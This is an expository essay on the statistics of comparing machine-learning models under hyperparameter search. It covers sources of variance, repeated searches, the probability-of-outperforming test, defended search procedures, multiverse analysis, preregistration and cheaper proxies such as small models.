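Many papers still run a random search and report only the winner's results. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025), for example, describes 20 random trials for each algorithm and test domain but gives only the average results of the selected models. Plotting a tuning curve would have needed no extra training, but it might have settled very little. A useful confidence band requires 6.25 trials for each trial of tuning budget it covers, so 20 trials support one only up to a budget of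 three trials. In 2023 Lourie and colleagues blamed the slow adoption of tuning curves on the lack of confidence bands. Those bands are now available, but many searches are too short for them to support a comparison.

Other researchers use search methods that the estimators don't cover. *When to Call an LLM* (2026) describes a 20-trial search on each of three emotion-recognition data sets that used earlier results to choose each new configuration. Such trials aren't independent, so a proper tuning curve would require repeating the entire search many times.

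The same search shows why a validation curve can mislead. On every data set, the gains were 3 to 4 points in validation but only 0.17 to 0.78 points on the test set. Confidence bands don't correct for this, because they describe how validation scores vary between searches, not how well those scores carry over to new data.

Developers of the largest models can't afford the hundreds of full-size trials needed to plot accuracy against tuning budget, so they tune small versions and apply the same settings to the full-size model.

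## Repeating the whole search to test a ranking

A tuning curve uses the trials of one search to estimate what other searches would have found. Running the whole search again with new random choices is a more direct way to check whether the same classifier wins. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did this three times for DomainBed. Many researchers instead search once and retrain the winning configuration with a few new seeds, so they can't tell whether the search was lucky.

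### Where the variation comes from

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) treats an accuracy figure as one draw from a random process. Chance affects how the data are split and which configurations the search tries. It also affects the training of the final model with the chosen configuration, through the starting parameters, augmentation, dropout and order of examples. A benchmark should estimate the average score over all these sources of variation.

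They measured each source separately on five tasks. Three were classification tasks, one with a VGG network on CIFAR-10 and two with BERT on text. The others were labelling the pixels of photographs and predicting how strongly protein fragments bind to an immune system molecule. For each source within training, they trained 200 times, varying only that source. To measure the effect of hyperparameter search, they ran each of several search methods 20 times independently, with 200 trials per run.

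New data splits caused the most variance. New starting parameters generally caused less than half as much, and a new order of examples and the hyperparameter search each caused about as much as the starting parameters. A paper that varies only the starting parameters therefore misses the largest source of variance. Much of the variation between splits comes from the size of the test set, since it closely matched what the number of test examples alone would produce.

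Let σ be the standard deviation of a score when all of these sources vary. With one run of each model, a lead has to exceed about 2.3σ to keep false alarms down to 5%. Bouthillier and colleagues found that the average published improvement on a public leaderboard site was about 2σ, slightly below that threshold.

### Repeating the search or only the training

The ideal procedure repeats everything k times, with a new split, a new search of T trials and a new final training each time. This takes about k × T training runs, and the variance of the average score falls to σ²/k. The cheaper procedure searches once and repeats only the final training, which takes about k + T runs. All k runs then share one configuration, so if the search happened to pick one that suits few other splits, every run suffers from it. If V is the variance of a single run and ρ the correlation between runs,

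variance of the average = V × (1/k + ρ × (k − 1)/k)

The variance of the average never falls below ρ × V, however many runs the researcher adds. If ρ is 0.1, a hundred runs reduce the variance about as much as nine independent ones would, and if ρ is 0.5, about as much as two. The researcher can lower ρ, and so make the average less noisy, by varying as much as possible between runs.

Bouthillier and colleagues confirmed this with 100 runs per task. Varying only the starting parameters was at best about as good as two full repeats. Varying only the data split was as good as two to ten full repeats, and varying everything except the search was as good as two to a hundred, depending on the task. Each version took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours for 100 full repeats. The faster procedure can therefore be almost as good as the ideal one or barely better than searching twice, and a researcher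 can't tell which without running several searches.

### The probability of outperforming

Bouthillier and colleagues also propose a test for deciding whether model A is better than model B. They train both on the same splits, with matching seeds where possible, and count the share of pairs in which A scores higher. This share estimates the probability that A outperforms B. Here are ten invented pairs of accuracies:

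| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91.2 | 90.4 | 92.0 | 91.1 | 90.8 | 91.6 | 90.1 | 91.9 | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| B | 90.7 | 90.6 | 91.3 | 90.5 | 90.9 | 90.9 | 89.8 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 90.7 |

A wins on seven of the ten splits, so the estimate is 0.7. Pairing helps because some splits, such as the seventh, are hard for both models. The difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.36 points, about half what unpaired runs would give.

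They measure the uncertainty with a bootstrap that resamples whole pairs. The middle 95% of the results spans 0.4 to 1.0. That interval includes 0.5, the score expected from two equally good models, so ten runs aren't enough to tell which model is better.

To pass the test, A needs an interval that lies entirely above 0.5 and has an upper end above 0.75. The second condition rules out tiny advantages that are statistically significant only because there were thousands of runs. With 29 pairs, A needs at least 20 wins to pass. At 20 wins, its share of wins is only 0.69, but the interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.86.

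The recommended number of runs, 29, comes from a standard formula. To limit both false alarms and missed improvements to 5% when the true probability is 0.75, the number of runs must be at least

((1.645 + 1.645) / (√6 × (0.75 − 0.5)))² ≈ 29

For a true probability of 0.55, the same formula gives about 720 runs. The formula was designed for a test that compares every run of A with every run of B, which is more sensitive than counting wins in matched pairs. A model with a true probability of 0.75 of winning each pair will win at least 20 of 29 pairs only about 83% of the time, so researchers may want more than 29 runs.

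In simulations based on the five tasks, comparing single runs missed about 75% of real improvements and gave false alarms about 10% of the time. The new test, with 50 runs, missed about 30% and gave about 5% false alarms. Requiring an average lead of 2σ over 50 runs missed about 90%, mostly because the threshold is so high. If A and B vary equally and independently, a model that wins 75% of the time leads by only about 1σ. A t-test would miss fewer improvements because it adjusts the threshold to the noise and the number of runs. In the ten-run example, A's average lead would be significant under a t-test, which accounts for how narrow A's three losses were.

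The probability also doesn't show whether an improvement is large enough to matter. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet has a standard deviation of 0.10 points across seeds, so if only the seed varied, a lead of 0.10 points could pass the test.

### Thirty searches for each of eight classifiers

Fregonara and colleagues followed this advice in their 36,000-model study, repeating every search 30 times at a total cost of about 8,000 GPU-hours. They used the probability of outperforming to compare selection rules rather than architectures, but their published means and standard deviations are enough to estimate it for the top two architectures on each benchmark. These estimates assume normally distributed scores and tuning on validation data:

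| Benchmark | First | Second | Lead (points) | Chance that first beats second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | MLP-Giant | MLP-Huge | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shake-Shake | ResNet-9 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| RTE | RoBERTa | DeBERTaV3-small | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| MRPC | DeBERTaV3-small | RoBERTa | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| CoLA | DeBERTaV3-small | RoBERTa | 1.25 | 0.85 |

On three of the five benchmarks, the second-ranked architecture would beat the first in more than 40% of comparisons that used one search per architecture. Averaging over 30 searches makes the ranking much more stable. When the researchers randomly resampled and re-averaged the 30 runs, on average fewer than one of the eight architectures overtook another. But the top architecture's leads on MNIST-1D, RTE and MRPC are at most about 1.2 times their standard errors, so even 30 complete searches don't establish which architecture is best there.

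Eight architectures also give 28 pairs to compare, and some could pass the test by luck. Bouthillier and colleagues suggest raising the threshold as the number of comparisons grows. They accept that in a competition with hundreds of entrants, the choice of winner is partly arbitrary.

### Opposite conclusions from two search spaces

Repeating a search measures the effect of luck, but every repeat uses the same search space. In *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) change the space, reproducing the VGG comparison in which SGD's lead over Adam disappears once the search also covers Adam's ε. Both searches were honest, and SGD's lead in the narrower one was clear relative to the noise. Repeating that search with new seeds would probably have increased confidence in a conclusion that a different grid overturns.

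To define protection against this, they imagine a demon who wants to mislead the researcher. The demon can run searches from any allowed search space, choose the seeds and delete unwelcome results, as long as the expected computing time stays within a limit t. A procedure for drawing conclusions is defended if the demon can't get it to conclude "A beats B" with one strategy and "A does not beat B" with another. Such a procedure also protects against ordinary carelessness.

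A defended procedure always exists. It concludes that A beats B only if the results support this and no set of searches within time t could have led an ordinary researcher to conclude that A does not beat B. The demon cannot make the procedure reach both conclusions, because the first requires that no such searches exist and the second requires that they do. The proof is sound but offers little practical help, because nobody can check every possible search.

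Being defended also doesn't mean being right. A procedure that never concludes anything is perfectly defended.

### The cost of a defended random search

Cooper and colleagues also give a version that a researcher could run:

1. Run K × R independent random trials.
2. Divide them into R groups of K trials.
3. Draw the usual conclusion from each group separately.
4. Accept a conclusion only if all R groups agree.

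The guarantee needs an assumption about how much the allowed search spaces can differ. No configuration may be more than e^γ times as likely under one of them as under another. If t is the demon's budget in trials, the number of groups must be at least

R = √(t × e^(γK) / K)

The number of trials the researcher needs grows only with the square root of the demon's available time, so resisting a demon with four times as much time takes twice as many trials. But the number also grows exponentially with γ × K. With groups of ten trials (K = 10) and a demon who can run 1,000 trials, the researcher needs 17 groups, or 170 trials, if no allowed search space makes any configuration more than 11% more likely than another allowed space does (γ = 0.1). If that factor is 2.7 (γ = 1), the researcher needs almost 15,000 trials, far more than the demon can run.

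The assumption also rules out the case that motivated the work, in which one search fixes ε at its default and another varies it. Some configurations are then possible in only one of the two searches, so no finite γ covers both. The theorem applies only to small differences between search spaces that contain the same configurations.

In their own experiment, the researchers used a looser rule. They ran 200 random trials for each of SGD, momentum and Adam, repeatedly drew 11 results at a time and took the majority verdict. SGD failed to beat Adam in 79% of the draws, and momentum failed in 83%. If they required 75% agreement, they could conclude that neither beats Adam. At 80% they could conclude this only for momentum, and at 90% for neither. The theorem doesn't cover this majority rule. The researchers had also already moved the range for ε to between ten billion and a trillion, where Adam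 did well.

Their most useful advice is to widen each range until accuracy starts to fall, and to explain how the ranges were chosen. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) restates the argument but accepts that finding an efficient defence depends on the task.

### Showing the result for every reasonable choice

Researchers can report how the conclusion varies across many reasonable choices of search space instead of defending one. Psychologists call this a multiverse analysis. They list the options at each step of a study and rerun it for every combination.

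In *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021) examined how much the ranking of 13 methods for predicting patients' survival can vary with the design of the benchmark. Starting from 18 cancer data sets, they varied which data sets to include, which of two performance measures to use, how to fill in missing scores and how to combine scores across data sets. A careful researcher could defend any of these options, and readers can't check whether someone chose them before or after seeing the results. This kind of analysis takes little compute because it reuses existing scores. Varying the hyperparameters takes more, since every new combination needs another training run.

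Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, reduce the computation required by using a statistical model to predict the results of untried configurations. Their search next tries the configuration that most reduces the overall uncertainty, whereas an ordinary search would try the most promising one. In a small example with a support vector machine that classifies breast tumours, a search for the highest accuracy found a single good region. With the same number of trials, their search showed that this region was part of a long plateau, along which the classifier's two settings could vary widely as long as they changed together.

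Bell and colleagues then returned to comparing Adam and SGD with momentum on VGG. Momentum was better over a wide range of learning rates, and Adam was better at very low ones. The learning rate explained almost all of the variation and ε almost none, which seems to contradict Cooper and colleagues. But Bell and colleagues tested ε only up to 0.0001, while the earlier studies found their effect at values above a million. Bell and colleagues also gave both optimisers the same learning rate in each comparison, although the same rate affects the two differently.

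A multiverse analysis therefore still depends on its search space. Bell and colleagues expect this criticism and reply that choosing ranges is more principled than choosing single values, and that stating the ranges lets others extend them. The reply is convincing, since readers can see from the stated range for ε why the studies disagree.

Their second analysis covered batch size and learning rate for three image networks. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, large batches did not harm any of the networks as long as the learning rate rose with the batch size. However, only 100 of the 224 trials met the standard for inclusion, and no network learned the third data set. All the experiments together took 1,138 GPU-hours and cost about $775.

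*Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) applies multiverse analysis to social-science research that relies on text classification. In its reanalysis of one such study, the choice of algorithm caused most of the variation in the estimates, while decisions such as whether to balance the training data mattered little. The effects mostly went in the same direction as in the original study.

### Stating the search space in advance

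A search space offers little protection if researchers can adjust it after seeing which classifier ranks first. Preregistration means publishing a time-stamped plan of the hypotheses, experiments and analysis before starting, then reporting any departures from it. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) points out that people use the word for both reviewed and unreviewed plans.

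*Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) suggests declaring the hyperparameter ranges in this way, and mentions several machine-learning workshops that accepted only preregistered work. Researchers often don't know good ranges until they have explored, so the paper suggests that they could register the search method instead, or run preliminary experiments first. Tuning by hand is harder to register. People who tune by hand usually don't specify a search space formally and may add options as they go, according to *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024), so nobody else can repeat their search exactly.

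Some economists have argued that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) replies that cheap experiments make it more necessary, because researchers can keep trying configurations until one works, without readers seeing the failures. The same argument applies to small classifiers. The paper also suggests registering a multiverse, including the rule for combining its results, and Bell and colleagues had proposed something similar. For a ranking, the rule might be that A must beat B in at least three quarters of the listed combinations.

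### Cheaper substitutes for repeated searches

The main objection to repeating searches is the amount of computation required. One run of the A2 recipe takes 220 processor-hours for ResNet-50, so repeating a modest 23-trial search 29 times would take about 147,000 processor-hours. Searching once and repeating only the final training 29 times would take about 11,400. For the largest models, even a second training run may be too expensive. Outsiders who can only use a finished model through a paid service can't repeat its training, and Bouthillier and colleagues say their method doesn't apply in that case.

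Researchers can use shared trial records to simulate a search without training any models. *ASAP* (2026), a study of automated tuning, uses two such collections. HPOBench covers XGBoost and random forests on tabular data, and PD1 covers neural networks including ResNet-50. When a search selects a configuration in PD1, it receives the recorded result of the closest stored trial. Repeating a search thousands of times then takes almost no computation, as it does with TabArena's stored results.

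These repeats all draw on the same trained models, so they measure luck in the search but not the effect of seeds or data outside the records. They also cover only the recorded settings. PD1 varies only the initial learning rate, two settings that control its decay, and momentum, so its records can't be used to test whether stronger augmentation would change which of two networks ranks higher.

**Smaller models** can stand in for large ones, but recent tests give different results on how well they preserve rankings. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) describes more than 20,000 training runs used to rank collections of training data for language models. With standard learning rates, the rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75. With much lower learning rates for the small models, it rose above 0.92. If the scores are roughly normal, the small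 models put about 12% of pairs in the wrong order at the lower rates, compared with at least 22% at the standard rates. The usual settings for small models may therefore not be the best ones for predicting a ranking.

*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. On two language tasks, small models' losses correlated highly with those of large models, even though the small models did no better than guessing. A small model's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful it is as a substitute for a large one.

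Both studies concern training data for language models, so they are only indirect evidence about ranking classifiers. Short training runs are another kind of substitute, and they can fail too, since the ranking of ResNet-18 and ViT-Ti reversed between the short and long recipes.

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) explains why more small experiments can't solve this problem. They can make us very certain of what happens at small scale, but only larger runs can show whether the result carries over. The paper also cites a case in which small models stopped being reliable for choosing training data once other training settings changed. A reasonable compromise is to use small models to eliminate weak candidates, then use the remaining budget for several full-size runs of the two or three leaders, with new splits and seeds each time.
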